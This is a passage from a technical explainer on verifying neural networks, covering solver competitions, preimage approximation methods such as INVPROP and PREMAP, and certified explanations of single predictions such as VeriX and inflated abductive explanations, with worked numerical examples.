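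The hardness proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle, called 3SAT, is to find true-or-false values for some variables that satisfy a list of clauses, each of the form "A or B or C", where each part is a variable or its negation. Nobody knows a method that solves every such puzzle quickly. Wurm builds the network from the function f, which two layers of ReLU units can compute. It equals 0 for negative numbers, 1 for numbers above 1, and the number itself in between:

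- for each variable x, one unit computes f(2x − 1), which stands for "x is true", and another computes f(1 − 2x), which stands for "x is false";
- for each clause, a unit adds the three relevant units and applies f, so it reaches 1 only if the clause is satisfied;
- the output unit adds the q clause units, subtracts q − 1 and applies a ReLU, so it reaches 1 only if all q clause units do.

The rule "if every input lies between 0 and 1, the output is below 1" is then true exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A fast way to check this one rule would therefore solve every such puzzle.

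The other half of the proof shows that a false rule always has a short refutation. The refutation lists which ReLU units are active and which linear conditions hold, and a computer can check it quickly by solving a system of linear constraints.

The theorem doesn't cover logistic networks like Thrun's. Wurm writes that for those, one would first have to specify whether the network computes the exponential function exactly or approximately, and how much computation that takes.

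A hardness result describes the worst case, and some large instances are easy. One benchmark in the competition consists of 100 puzzles of this kind, translated into ReLU networks, with up to 100 variables and up to five clauses per variable. Four programs solved all of them within the time limits.

### What current solvers can handle

The competition gives each program the same problems and hardware of equal cost, with a time limit for each problem. A program earns points by proving a property or finding a counterexample, and loses 15 times as many for a wrong answer as it earns for a right one. In 2026 the winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,982 properties and refuted 1,182, which together made up 94% of the 3,373 problems in the main part. One of its answers was judged incorrect.

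α,β-CROWN combines most of the ideas above. It starts with CROWN's linear bounds and adjusts the slopes of the lines by gradient ascent to make the bounds as tight as possible. When they don't settle a problem, it branches and includes each branch's conditions in the next calculation of bounds. Graphics processors handle many branches at once, and for smaller networks the program also uses mixed-integer programming. CORA, which came sixth, adds a step closer to Thrun's, using the condition on the output to narrow the region that could contain a counterexample.

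Three entries happen to show how much each of these ideas contributes. Agate uses plain intervals and splits the inputs. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic program, uses linear bounds without branching. The table shows how many true properties each proved on ACAS Xu and on safeNLP, a set of networks that classify sentences.

| Program | Method | ACAS Xu (139 true) | safeNLP (418 true) |
|---|---|---|---|
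| Agate | Intervals, splitting inputs | 85 | 162 |
| SuperSimple | Linear bounds, no branching | 54 | 161 |
| α,β-CROWN | Linear bounds with branching | 139 | 418 |

Neither tight bounds nor splitting was enough alone. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because Agate is an early version and SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor. But Agate's other results are consistent with splitting taking more computation as the number of inputs grows. ACAS Xu has five inputs and safeNLP has 30, and Agate proved no properties of the image classifiers it attempted, which have hundreds or thousands of inputs.

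Network size matters less than one might expect. The next table shows the results Ladner and colleagues report for α,β-CROWN on some of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Property | Parameters | Inputs | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cersyve | A controller's safety condition holds in every state | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 of 12 |
| safeNLP | Every point in a box belongs to the positive class | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
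| ACAS Xu | Collision advice is right over a range of situations | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | Small changes to a photograph don't change the class | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 | The same | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| VGG-16 | The same | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

The solver settled every problem for VGG-16 but only 62% of the problems for transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Transformers contain more kinds of nonlinear operation, and each one loosens the bounds. That benchmark's organisers had removed photographs that a simple method could verify, so the 62% figure understates how often the solver would succeed on ordinary photographs.

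Another program, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but this result needs independent confirmation. The benchmark leaves out nearly all problems with known counterexamples, so it would rarely catch a false claim of proof. The organisers also penalised ACT for ten answers on other benchmarks.

The image benchmarks use tiny boxes. For the transformers, each colour value may change by only 1/255 of its range. A proof for such a box shows that small changes to one photograph don't change its classification. Thrun's rules are meant to describe a large part of the input space, so their closest modern equivalents are the problems with few inputs and wide boxes. In safeNLP, each box encloses many rewordings of one sentence, after another model has turned them into lists of 30 numbers. The claim that the whole box belongs to the positive class has the same form as Thrun's rules,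 and 662 of the 1,080 claims were false.

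## Working backwards from a class to its inputs

A rule goes from a box of inputs to a class. One can also start from the class and look for the inputs that lead to it. The set of all those inputs is the preimage of the class.

Finding the exact preimage takes too much computation for most networks, so methods usually find an outer or an inner approximation. An outer approximation contains every input that leads to the class, and possibly others. An inner approximation contains only inputs that lead to the class, but may miss some. The box in an extracted rule has to be an inner approximation, because a single input of another class would make the rule false.

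### What the backward phase produces

Thrun's backward phase never discards an input that meets the output condition, so the final box is an outer approximation.

In the exclusive-or network, suppose both inputs run from 0 to 0.8 and the output must be at most 0.5, so that the class is "not C". The first two sweeps leave the inputs alone. Their upper limits then fall to 0.534, 0.350 and 0.338, and settle at 0.337. No contradiction appears, because the starting box does contain inputs outside C. They form the triangle where x1 + x2 is at most 0.337, and the final box is the smallest one that contains this triangle. For inputs in the starting box, the analysis has proved that:

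if the class is not C, then x1 ≤ 0.337 and x2 ≤ 0.337

An extracted rule must go from a box to a class, and the outer box doesn't guarantee "not C". The point (0.3, 0.3) lies in that box, but its output is 0.807, so it belongs to C. A rule for "not C" needs a box inside the triangle. The largest one runs from 0 to about 0.168 in both inputs and has a quarter of the outer box's area.

The outer box does give rules for C, however. Every input outside C lies in it, so the rest of the starting box must belong to C. That leaves two rules, again for inputs up to 0.8:

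if x1 > 0.337, then C

if x2 > 0.337, then C

Together they cover about 90% of the part of C in the starting box, and they come from a single run of the analysis. A successful negation test is the special case in which the outer box for "not C" is empty, so the whole starting box belongs to C. With more than two classes, each rival class has its own outer region, which contains every input where that rival scores at least as high as C. Inputs outside all of these regions belong to C.

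This stops working if the other class has members on opposite sides of the input space. The network excludes both (0, 0) and (1, 1) from C, and the smallest box that contains both corners is the full square from 0 to 1, so nothing remains for C. Cutting each input's range at 0.5 solves the problem. The analysis reaches a contradiction in two of the four smaller squares, and in the other two the inputs outside C fit into boxes of side 0.337 at (0, 0) and (1, 1). Everything outside those two boxes belongs to C and makes up about 87% of the class.

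Forets and Schilling (2023), in *The inverse problem for neural networks*, repeated Thrun's exclusive-or experiment by passing intervals forwards and backwards through the network. In one run they required the first input to be at least 0.8 and the output to be at least 0.5. The second input then had to be at most 0.41, and the upper bound on the output fell to 0.86, compared with 0.94 from forward propagation alone. This gives the rule that if the first input is at least 0.8 and the second is above 0.41, the output is below 0.5. The paper prints the first input's range as 0 to 2, but the published weights give these results for 0.8 to 1.

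### Carrying polyhedra backwards

A box can't follow a slanted boundary, so an outer box often includes many inputs of the wrong class. Maire (1999) instead carried polyhedra backwards through the network in *Rule-extraction by back propagation of polyhedra*. A polyhedron is the set of points that satisfy a finite list of linear conditions. Its flat sides can be at any angle, and it may extend to infinity.

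Going back through the weights is easy. If the net inputs of a layer are Wx + b, where W holds the weights and b the biases, then the condition A(Wx + b) ≤ d on the net inputs is the same as this condition on the incoming activations x:

AWx ≤ d − Ab

The result is another polyhedron, and no information is lost. The transfer function is harder to handle, because a logistic unit turns flat sides into curved ones. According to Forets and Schilling, Maire replaced the curve with straight pieces, so in general his method gives only an approximate preimage.

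An approximation of this kind may include some wrong inputs and miss some right ones, so it is neither inner nor outer. *Representation Learning for Exact Preimages* (2026) proves that if a substitute function never differs from the original by more than ε, the inputs for which the substitute is at most g include every input for which the original is at most g − ε, and none for which the original exceeds g + ε. Lowering the substitute's threshold by ε therefore gives an inner approximation for the original, and raising it by ε gives an outer one.

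ReLU units need no such correction, because they already consist of two straight pieces. Forets and Schilling use this to compute the preimage exactly. In one of their examples, a layer has two ReLU units whose activations h1 and h2 must satisfy 0 ≤ −0.46h1 + 0.32h2 ≤ 1. Writing n1 and n2 for the net inputs, there are four cases:

- If both net inputs are positive, the units pass them on unchanged, so n1 and n2 must satisfy the same condition.
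- If only n2 is positive, h1 is 0, and n2 can be at most 3.125.
- If only n1 is positive, h2 is 0, and −0.46n1 would have to be at least 0, which is impossible.
- If neither is positive, both activations are 0 and the condition always holds.

One polyhedron has become three. The next layer back splits each of these in the same way, so k layers of n ReLU units can produce up to 2^(kn) pieces, or about a million with 20 units in total. Forets and Schilling found that most of the pieces were empty in networks with many units per layer, but a program still has to identify them. In a network with two inputs, enclosing the pieces in boxes made the calculation about 100 times faster but the outer approximation coarser.

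An exact preimage can answer questions that are hard to answer by starting from the inputs. Forets and Schilling trained a network with six hidden units to compute x²/20 for x between −20 and 20, where the answer never exceeds 20, then looked for the inputs that give an output between 100 and 105. The preimage consists of two intervals, from −80.88 to −77.35 and from 68.46 to 71.48, which testing inputs between −20 and 20 would never have found. The correct intervals run from −45.83 to −44.72 and from 44.72 to 45.83. So outside the training range, the network's output still rises on both sides, but less steeply than x²/20 and not symmetrically.

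### INVPROP: outer approximations of larger networks

*Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) bounds the preimage without listing the pieces. For a chosen direction, its method, INVPROP, computes a limit on how far the preimage can extend in that direction. Each limit is a linear condition that the whole preimage satisfies, so the inputs that meet any set of these conditions form an outer approximation. A lower and an upper limit on each input give a box, and limits in other directions add slanted sides.

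The condition on the output enters through a multiplier. Suppose the inputs lie between 0 and 1 and the class is x1 + x2 ≤ 0.6, and the aim is to find the largest possible x1. For every input in the class, x1 + x2 − 0.6 is at most 0, so for any γ ≥ 0:

x1 ≤ x1 − γ(x1 + x2 − 0.6)

With γ = 1, the right-hand side is 0.6 − x2, which is at most 0.6, so x1 can't exceed 0.6. With γ = 0, the condition on the output has no effect, and the limit stays at 1. In a real network, INVPROP replaces the network's output with linear bounds and adjusts the multipliers by gradient ascent, without a linear programming solver.

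INVPROP also tightens the bounds on hidden units, and it does so repeatedly for the same reason that Thrun's method needs several sweeps. In one control problem, the repetition narrowed the intervals in a hidden layer by a factor of about 100 and shrank the outer region by a factor of about 10,000. But the computation grows with the square of the number of layers if the bounds are tightened in every layer.

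In that control problem, a small network steers a moving object with a position and a velocity. Kotha and colleagues wanted to find every state from which the object would be inside an obstacle ten steps later. An outer approximation is suitable here because a controller that avoids the whole region also avoids every dangerous state. Chaining ten copies of the system gives a network with 21 layers. In 17.9 seconds, INVPROP used 40 limits in different directions to find a region 1.46 times as large as the true one. The best earlier method, ReBreach-LP, took 42.9 seconds and found a region about 4,000 times too large.

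They also tested a flying robot with six inputs and a controller with layers of 26, 26, 9, 9 and 3 units. INVPROP took 214 seconds to find a box with a volume of 0.0000249 in the three position inputs. ReBreach-LP took 662 seconds to find one with a volume of 0.064. By these figures, INVPROP's box is about 2,570 times smaller, although the paper's text gives 257.

Tighter bounds can't help beyond a certain point if the preimage has an irregular shape. Another test used a network with layers of 200, 200, 3 and 2 units that separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. A single INVPROP region for the familiar inputs was 4.39 times as large as the true preimage. An exact solver using the same 40 directions took 26 minutes and still gave a region 1.47 times as large, because a region defined by one list of linear conditions has no dents. Cutting the input space into four and running INVPROP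 on each part took 12 seconds and reduced the ratio to 1.14.

The method has since become part of α,β-CROWN, the solver that won the 2026 competition. The solver uses it in the negation test, where it assumes that the network is wrong and uses that assumption to tighten bounds on hidden units, as Thrun did. On an object detector with 167,000 units, this raised the number of proofs from 48 to 54 among the 116 problems that the solver couldn't settle immediately. The gain was modest, but Kotha and colleagues applied the technique only to the last two intermediate layers.

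### PREMAP: inner and outer approximations together

An extracted rule needs an inner approximation, which linear bounds can supply. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) bounds the difference between two classes' scores from below and above by linear functions of the inputs. The first class is certain to score at least as high as the second wherever the lower function is at least 0, and certain to score lower wherever the upper function is negative. The first version of the work, *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023), concentrated on inner approximations.

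Their running example is a network that assigns points in a 2 × 2 square to four parking lots, one in each quarter. For the score of lot 1 minus the score of lot 2, the bounds over the whole square are:

lower: −4.12x1 + x2 + 2.98

upper: −12.23x1 − x2 + 15.18

At (0.5, 0.5) the lower bound is 1.42, so lot 1 beats lot 2. At (1.5, 0.5) the upper bound is −3.67, so lot 2 beats lot 1. At (1, 0.5) the bounds are −0.64 and 2.45, so they don't determine which lot wins. The points where all three lower bounds for lot 1 are at least 0 form a polyhedron inside lot 1's preimage. The points where all three upper bounds are at least 0 form a polyhedron that contains the preimage.

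PREMAP then improves the approximation by splitting. It uses sampling to estimate which part of the input space has the largest gap between the approximation and the preimage, cuts that part in two and computes new bounds for each half. A poor estimate can lead to a less useful cut, but each inner piece still contains only inputs of the right class. As in the splitting search for boxes, the pieces don't overlap.

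The table gives results for five tasks. Coverage is the approximation's volume as a percentage of the preimage's volume, so outer approximations exceed 100%. The figures for the parking and aircraft tasks are averages over several preimages, and those for the other three tasks are for the largest input region tested.

| Task | Inputs | Hidden units | Inner approximation | Outer approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
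| Parking | 2 | 20 | 4 pieces, 94.5%, 1.1 s | 4 pieces, 108.1%, 1.1 s |
| Aircraft collision advice | 4 (one fixed) | 21 | 15 pieces, 90.8%, 10.8 s | 1 piece, 104.1%, 1.0 s |
| Balancing a pole | 4 | 128 | 66 pieces, 75.5%, 31 s | 22 pieces, 124.6%, 11 s |
| Landing a spacecraft | 8 | 128 | 97 pieces, 75.1%, 76 s | 90 pieces, 124.9%, 72 s |
| Flying in formation | 8 | 512 | 677 pieces, 75.0%, 590 s | 43 pieces, 124.4%, 42 s |

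The percentages mostly reflect the program's stopping targets, which Zhang and colleagues set at 90% and 110% for the first two tasks and 75% and 125% for the others. Higher targets take more pieces, and for formation flying the number rises steeply as coverage approaches 100%. An exact method took 53 minutes on average for the parking network and 106 minutes for the aircraft networks, and couldn't handle the larger networks.

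For images, PREMAP splits on whether a hidden ReLU unit is active, because choosing among hundreds of inputs takes too much memory. One test used a handwritten-digit network with six layers of 100 units, and a box of images in which each of the 784 pixels could change by up to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. PREMAP covered 75.1% of the correctly classified part of this box with 563 pieces in about six minutes. It did worse when a patch of 4 × 4 pixels in the centre of the image could change completely, covering 43% with 678 pieces.

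These pieces are useful when the negation test fails. In one pole-balancing problem, α,β-CROWN correctly reported that the network did not choose the same action throughout a box. PREMAP found two pieces in which the network always chose the same action, together covering 94.9% of the preimage. In a problem with digits, α,β-CROWN ran out of time, whereas PREMAP covered 100% of the box with two pieces in three seconds. That 100% is an estimate from samples, though, so it doesn't prove that the whole box has one class.

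INVPROP compares better with PREMAP than the PREMAP paper suggests. For formation flying, PREMAP's inner approximation covered 76.5% of the preimage in 13 seconds, while INVPROP's covered 44.1% in six minutes. But for balancing a pole, INVPROP's outer region was tighter, at 111.9% of the preimage compared with PREMAP's 124.2%, though it took 225 seconds instead of 6. PREMAP stopped at 124.2% because it had reached its target. Zhang and colleagues attribute PREMAP's speed mainly to how it chooses where to split, and propose combining this splitting method with INVPROP's tighter bounds.

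Later work uses both kinds of approximation. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) builds inner and outer regions from the same pair of linear bounds. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, argue that provable methods can't scale much further because the problem is #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting the solutions of a puzzle such as 3SAT. Their program, RF-ProVe, uses randomised decision trees to propose regions and refines them with more samples. It guarantees only with high confidence that a region contains few exceptions, so the region can describe a network well but can't support a rule without exceptions.

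### Boxes or polyhedra

Describing a slanted boundary takes far fewer polyhedra than boxes. The class x1 + x2 ≤ 1 is a single polyhedron, but no finite number of boxes can cover it exactly. The advantage grows with the number of inputs, because a flat boundary still takes one linear condition while the number of boxes needed to approximate it rises steeply.

Polyhedra are much harder to read as rules than boxes. A box with eight inputs has at most 16 limits, each about one input. In the formation-flying task, an inner piece has those 16 limits and six slanted conditions, each with eight coefficients and a constant, or 70 numbers in all. Together, the 677 pieces contain about 47,000 numbers. For the digits, the nine comparisons with rival classes alone take more than 7,000 numbers per piece. Kotha and colleagues also expect boxes to suit INVPROP best when there are many inputs, though for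 a different reason: a box needs only two limits per input, while a rounder shape needs many more.

Some slanted conditions are easy to understand, such as a limit on the sum of two weights in kilograms. An m-of-n rule is also easy to understand, because all its coefficients are 1 or −1. But "−4.12x1 + x2 + 2.98 ≥ 0" means little to most people, especially if x1 is a temperature and x2 a pressure.

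One compromise is to compute a polyhedron first and then place a box inside it. Checking whether the box fits takes only the arithmetic of a single unit, with each input at its least favourable limit. In the parking example, x2 is never below 0, so the lower bound stays positive whenever x1 is at most 0.72. This gives a readable rule, "if x1 ≤ 0.72, lot 1 scores higher than lot 2". The rule covers fewer inputs than the slanted condition, which also proves that lot 1 scores higher at (0.9, 0.9), for example.

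## Using certified ranges to explain a single prediction

The methods so far try to describe a whole class, but often people only want to know why the network classified one particular input as it did. A certified box grown around that input can show why. If a variable's interval widened to its whole range, the variable can take any value without changing the class, provided the others stay inside the box. The variables that still have limits are the reasons for the prediction.

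Thrun's rule that a robot-arm position is safe if a2 ≤ 90.5° and a3 ≤ 27.3° can be read as one explanation of why the position it was generalized from is safe. The second and third joints are within those limits, which is enough whatever the angles of the other three joints.

### Abductive and inflated explanations

An abductive explanation is a set of variables such that fixing them at their values in the given input guarantees the predicted class, whatever values the other variables take. The set must also be minimal, meaning that the guarantee fails if any variable in it is allowed to vary.

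Exact values explain a prediction poorly when the variables are measurements, because a rule about patients who are exactly 1.825 metres tall applies to almost nobody. In *Delivering Inflated Explanations*, Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2023) therefore widen each fixed value as far as the guarantee allows, producing an "inflated explanation". A number becomes an interval, such as 1.75 to 1.84 metres, which covers many patients. A category becomes a list, such as "red, blue, green or black".

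A made-up example shows how the order of these steps affects the result. A single output unit decides on loans from an applicant's income (x1), savings (x2) and time in the current job (x3), each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It approves the loan if its net input is above 0:

net = 3x1 + 2x2 + 2x3 − 2.5

An applicant with the values (0.9, 0.8, 0.7) has a net input of 3.2 and gets the loan. All the weights are positive, so the worst case for a released variable is 0.

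If we release income first, the net input is at least 1.6 + 1.4 − 2.5 = 0.5, so the loan is still certain. Releasing savings as well would lower the minimum to −1.1, and releasing job time instead would lower it to −0.9, so both values must stay fixed. The explanation is "savings are 0.8 and job time is 0.7".

If we release savings first and then job time, the worst cases are 1.6 and 0.2, so we can drop both variables. We must then keep income, and the explanation is "income is 0.9".

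Both explanations are valid and minimal, yet they share no variables. The first is longer than the second, so a minimal explanation need not be the smallest one. The next table shows the effect of widening the remaining values. Its last row comes from skipping the search for a minimal set and lowering all three limits by equal amounts, as in the growing search.

| Order of steps | Rule for approval | Share of input space |
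|---|---|---|
| Release savings and job time, widen income | x1 > 0.833 | 16.7% |
| Release income, widen savings, then job time | x2 > 0.55 and x3 ≥ 0.7 | 13.5% |
| Release income, widen job time, then savings | x2 ≥ 0.8 and x3 > 0.45 | 11.0% |
| Widen all three together | x1 > 0.443, x2 > 0.343 and x3 > 0.243 | 27.7% |

The rule with the most conditions covers the most applicants. Letting a variable take any value removes a condition but uses up slack that could have widened the ranges of the other variables, so the shortest explanation may not be the most general.

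"Irrelevant" here means irrelevant to one particular guarantee. Two of these rules omit income, although it has the largest weight. A grading example by Izza and colleagues shows the same thing. A student's score is the higher of two numbers, the mark for a research project and a weighted average of quiz (30%), exam (60%) and homework (10%). All marks are out of 10, and a score of at least 7 but below 9 earns a B. One student has 5 for the quiz, 10 for the exam, 5 for homework and 8 for the project.

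The abductive explanation for this student's B consists of the quiz and project marks. The project mark alone guarantees at least a B, and with 5 in the quiz, even full marks in the exam and homework give an average of only 8.5, which is too low for an A. The explanation leaves out the exam mark, although the exam counts the most. The paper says that considering the marks in a different order would give a different explanation, but in this case every order gives the same one. Widening the ranges of the quiz and project marks in steps of 0.2 produces the rule "if the quiz mark is at most 6.6 and the project mark is between 7 and 8.8, the grade is B".

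Izza and colleagues tested their method on random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. They trained a forest of 100 trees on each of 38 datasets, which had 4 to 64 variables. The average time to inflate an explanation ranged from 0.02 to 144 seconds across datasets, with a mean of 7.1 seconds. The method widened the allowed values on all but three datasets, which contain only true-or-false variables. Widening a true-or-false variable would allow both of its values and so remove it from the explanation.

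Widening a range is easier with a forest because it compares each variable with a finite list of thresholds, and the predicted class can change only at a threshold. A network has no such list, so every attempt to move a limit needs a new proof.

### VeriX: explanations made of pixels

An abductive explanation lets the released variables take any value. For images this is often too demanding, since nearly every pixel may matter if enough others can turn black or white. The program in *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) instead looks for a set of pixels whose values guarantee the class as long as every other pixel changes by at most a chosen amount ε.

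VeriX goes through the pixels one at a time. For each, it uses a solver to check whether the class is guaranteed to stay the same when that pixel and all those already released can change by up to ε. If so, it releases the pixel. Otherwise, the pixel stays in the explanation, and the solver returns an altered image that the network classifies differently, which shows why the pixel matters.

Some of these pixels are in places people would overlook. The explanation for a handwritten 2 included parts of the black background, because white pixels there could have turned the digit into a 0 or a 3.

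The order matters here, as it did for the loan. VeriX first changes each pixel on its own, measures the effect on the network's confidence, and starts with the pixels that have the least effect. On handwritten digits with 784 pixels and ε at 5% of the brightness range, explanations found this way contained 181 pixels on average and took about 175 seconds each. With a random order, they contained 294 pixels on average.

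VeriX can use an incomplete solver. If the solver can't answer a query, VeriX keeps the pixel, so the explanation is still valid but may be longer than necessary. With a faster method based only on linear bounds, the average time for digits fell to 106 seconds, but the explanations grew to 331 pixels. This method also made larger networks manageable. With ε at 3%, an explanation took about half an hour for a digit network with 50,960 ReLU units and almost two and a half hours for a traffic-sign network with 106,416.

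The successor, VeriX+, releases pixels in batches. If the solver proves that half of the pixels can change together, the program doesn't need to test them individually. VeriX+ also chooses a better order for testing pixels by computing how much changing each one by up to ε could lower the score of the predicted class. The table compares average results from *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024). The digit images have 784 pixels and an ε of 5%, and the other images have 1,024 pixels and an ε of 1%.

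| Images and network type | VeriX | VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 187 pixels, 92 s | 180 pixels, 28 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 106 pixels, 439 s | 101 pixels, 42 s |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 529 pixels, 615 s | 334 pixels, 150 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 569 pixels, 1,898 s | 356 pixels, 251 s |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 589 pixels, 438 s | 466 pixels, 239 s |
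| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 665 pixels, 1,617 s | 554 pixels, 371 s |

Even the improved explanations cover between an eighth and more than half of the image. They are too large to read as rules, though they can be displayed as a highlighted region. Their size also depends heavily on ε. For one handwritten 0, every pixel became irrelevant when ε was 1%, because no change that small could alter the class. A pixel outside the explanation may still matter for larger changes.

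The number of pixels can help detect wrong answers. For the fully connected digit network, Wu and colleagues found an average of 177 pixels when the network was right and 399 when it was wrong. A simple classifier using this number and the network's confidence recognised wrong answers with 82% accuracy on a test set with roughly equal numbers of right and wrong answers. For traffic signs, the accuracy was 73%.

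### One variable at a time

Adam and Likas (2023), in *A Set Membership Approach to Discovering Feature Relevance*, reduce the computation by varying one variable and keeping the others at their original values. They use the splitting search described earlier to find which parts of that variable's range keep the output within a target range. Because the search splits only one dimension, the number of pieces doesn't grow exponentially with the number of variables. The search can also find several separate intervals, whereas growing a box finds only the one around the original value.

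The relevance of a variable is 1 minus the share of its range that keeps the output on target. In one test, a network with two hidden units identified the species of an iris from four measurements, and the target was an output between 0.8 and 1. For one flower, the relevance was 0.70 for petal length, 0.25 for sepal length, 0.21 for petal width and 0 for sepal width. So the output would have stayed on target for any sepal width, but for only about 30% of the possible petal lengths.

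Adam and Likas also applied the method to a digit network with 100 hidden units, running a separate search for each of the 784 pixels. They call the algorithm particularly efficient but report no running times.

These ranges don't combine into a box, because each one assumes that the other variables stay fixed. In the loan example, the applicant gets the loan even with an income of 0 if only income changes. The same is true of savings alone and of job time alone, so all three variables have a relevance of 0. But an applicant with 0 for both income and savings doesn't get the loan if job time stays at 0.7. An abductive explanation avoids this problem because it considers all the released variables together.

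### Explanations with slanted boundaries

A box can't express that high savings make up for a low income. Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025), in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, capture such relations by using more of the information in a proof by contradiction. For the loan applicant, the proof combines two incompatible statements, one from the applicant's values and one from the assumption that the unit refuses the loan:

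3x1 + 2x2 + 2x3 = 5.7

3x1 + 2x2 + 2x3 ≤ 2.5

Any cutoff between these numbers separates the two. For example, the condition "3x1 + 2x2 + 2x3 ≥ 4.1" is true of the applicant and rules out a refusal, so the unit approves everyone who satisfies it. Logicians call a condition like this a Craig interpolant. It follows from the first statement, contradicts the second, and contains only variables that appear in both. When the first statement describes the input and the second describes the network and the opposite class, the shared variables are the network's inputs, and the interpolant is a certified rule whose region contains the original input.

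Labbaf and colleagues use several algorithms that place the cutoff differently. In this example, one would place it at the applicant's total of 5.7, another just above 2.5, which includes the whole class, and a third halfway between them, at 4.1. If the network has hidden units, the proof has many cases, and the interpolant combines many linear conditions.

They compared this with the other kinds of explanation on a network with one hidden layer of 50 units that predicts heart attack risk from 13 medical variables. They wrote their own version of interval explanations for networks because the program by Izza and colleagues works only on tree-based models. The table gives averages over 303 patients.

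| Kind of explanation | Variables no longer fixed to one value | Conditions | Solver calls | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abductive | 38% | 8.1 | 13 | 0.08 |
| Intervals | 79% | 9.3 | 40.4 | 0.53 |
| Interpolant | 100% | 51.0 | 1 | 0.04 |

Labbaf and colleagues strictly limited the number of attempts, so the interval method might have widened more variables with more time. Interpolation avoids such a search, but its explanations have 51 conditions to read instead of about nine. Removing every unnecessary condition reduced one version from 51 to an average of 3.8 and took 17 seconds per explanation.

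This clean-up could not finish within the limit of two hours per dataset for the two larger networks. One of them estimates obesity levels from 15 variables with hidden layers of 10, 20 and 10 units, and its interpolants took 0.3 to 0.4 seconds each. The other classifies digits with a hidden layer of 200 units. Its interpolants took about 10 seconds and averaged between 209 and 67,331 conditions, depending on the algorithm.

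Labbaf and colleagues also compared how their interpolation program and VeriX scale. As the images grew from 10 × 10 to 50 × 50 pixels, VeriX slowed down much more than interpolation, because it needs at least one solver query per pixel and interpolation needs only one in total. When the network grew from one to four hidden layers, interpolation slowed down more than VeriX, probably because its solver has no special techniques for neural networks.

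### Rules found by sampling

Anchors (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) and LORE (2018) find rules that explain a single prediction by running the model on many altered inputs. Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik note in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (2021) that such rules describe a model's behaviour near one input but don't reveal global patterns.

LORE generates artificial neighbours of the input, fits a decision tree to the model's predictions for them, and gives the path that leads to the input's prediction as a rule. It also reports nearby paths to other classes, which suggest changes to the input that would alter the prediction. The rule is reliable only to the extent that the tree matches the model.

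Anchors adds conditions to a rule until samples show, with a chosen level of statistical confidence, that the rule's precision exceeds a threshold such as 95%. Precision is the share of altered inputs satisfying the rule that the model puts in the same class as the original. The guarantee applies to an average over one particular way of altering inputs, so the model may still put some inputs that satisfy the rule in a different class.

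In the loan example, the rule "if income is at least 0.5, the unit approves" has a precision of 97.2% when we sample applicants evenly, so it passes a threshold of 95%. It covers half of the input space, three times as much as the certified rule, which requires income above 0.833. But the exceptions are concentrated among applicants with savings and job time both below 0.25. The unit refuses a third of the applicants in this group who satisfy the rule. If most real applicants belong to this group, the precision in practice is far below 95%.

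Wu and colleagues tested Anchors on 100 digits and 100 traffic signs. They kept the pixels in each explanation and replaced the rest with parts of other images. The table gives the share of explanations for which the class never changed.

| Replacements tried | Digits | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 85% | 72% |
| 100 | 52% | 23% |
| 500 | 40% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 15% |

These results are consistent with the precision Anchors is designed to provide, but they show how different high precision is from a guarantee. A rule with a precision of exactly 95% would hold for all of 10 independent replacements about 60% of the time, and for all of 100 replacements less than 1% of the time.

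The VeriX paper lists 100% for its own explanations, but only for changes of up to 5% for digits and 0.5% for traffic signs. This doesn't show that the explanations would still hold against a new background. The small changes also help explain why VeriX needed only 181 pixels for a digit while Anchors needed 495.

A more direct comparison would check sampled rules with a solver. Izza and colleagues cite earlier studies as evidence that explanation methods without formal guarantees lack rigour, but give no error rates. For the rule about incomes of at least 0.5, a solver would find exceptions such as (0.5, 0, 0). A search could then raise the limit until the solver proved the rule, at just above 0.833. Sampling could therefore produce candidate rules quickly, and a solver could be used to correct them.

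This combination requires access to the weights and a network small enough to analyse. Anchors and LORE, like Trepan, require neither. They mostly run the model, so they can handle models far too large for exact solvers. In the VeriX comparison, Anchors took 13 seconds per digit and 26 seconds per traffic sign, while VeriX took 175 and 854 seconds.

Sampling also handles data that mix numbers, categories and text easily, because it generates altered inputs without having to translate them into constraints for a solver. If those inputs resemble real cases, the rule doesn't have to hold for combinations of values that never occur. A certified explanation has to hold for every combination its constraints allow, so it may include conditions that make no difference in practice.

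## What a rule does not guarantee

A proved rule covers only the inputs inside its box. It describes how one particular network behaves on those inputs, and the network's outputs may be wrong.

### Inputs outside every box

Suppose a network has one input, a temperature T between 0 and 100 degrees, and works with x = T/100:

h1 = σ(8x − 2)

h2 = σ(8x − 6)

output = σ(6h1 − 6h2 − 2)

This is the exclusive-or network with the same value fed to both inputs. It classifies a temperature as "safe" if the output exceeds 0.5, which happens between about 17 and 83 degrees. A search starts at 50 degrees, widens the interval by one degree at each end, and tests it by forward propagation alone. It stops at this rule:

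if 34 ≤ T ≤ 66, then safe

| Temperature | Output | Network's class | Class proved by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.929 | Safe | Safe |
| 25 | 0.709 | Safe | None |
| 10 | 0.344 | Unsafe | None |

The rule doesn't distinguish between 25 degrees, where the class is still "safe" but nobody has proved it, and 10 degrees, where the class has changed.

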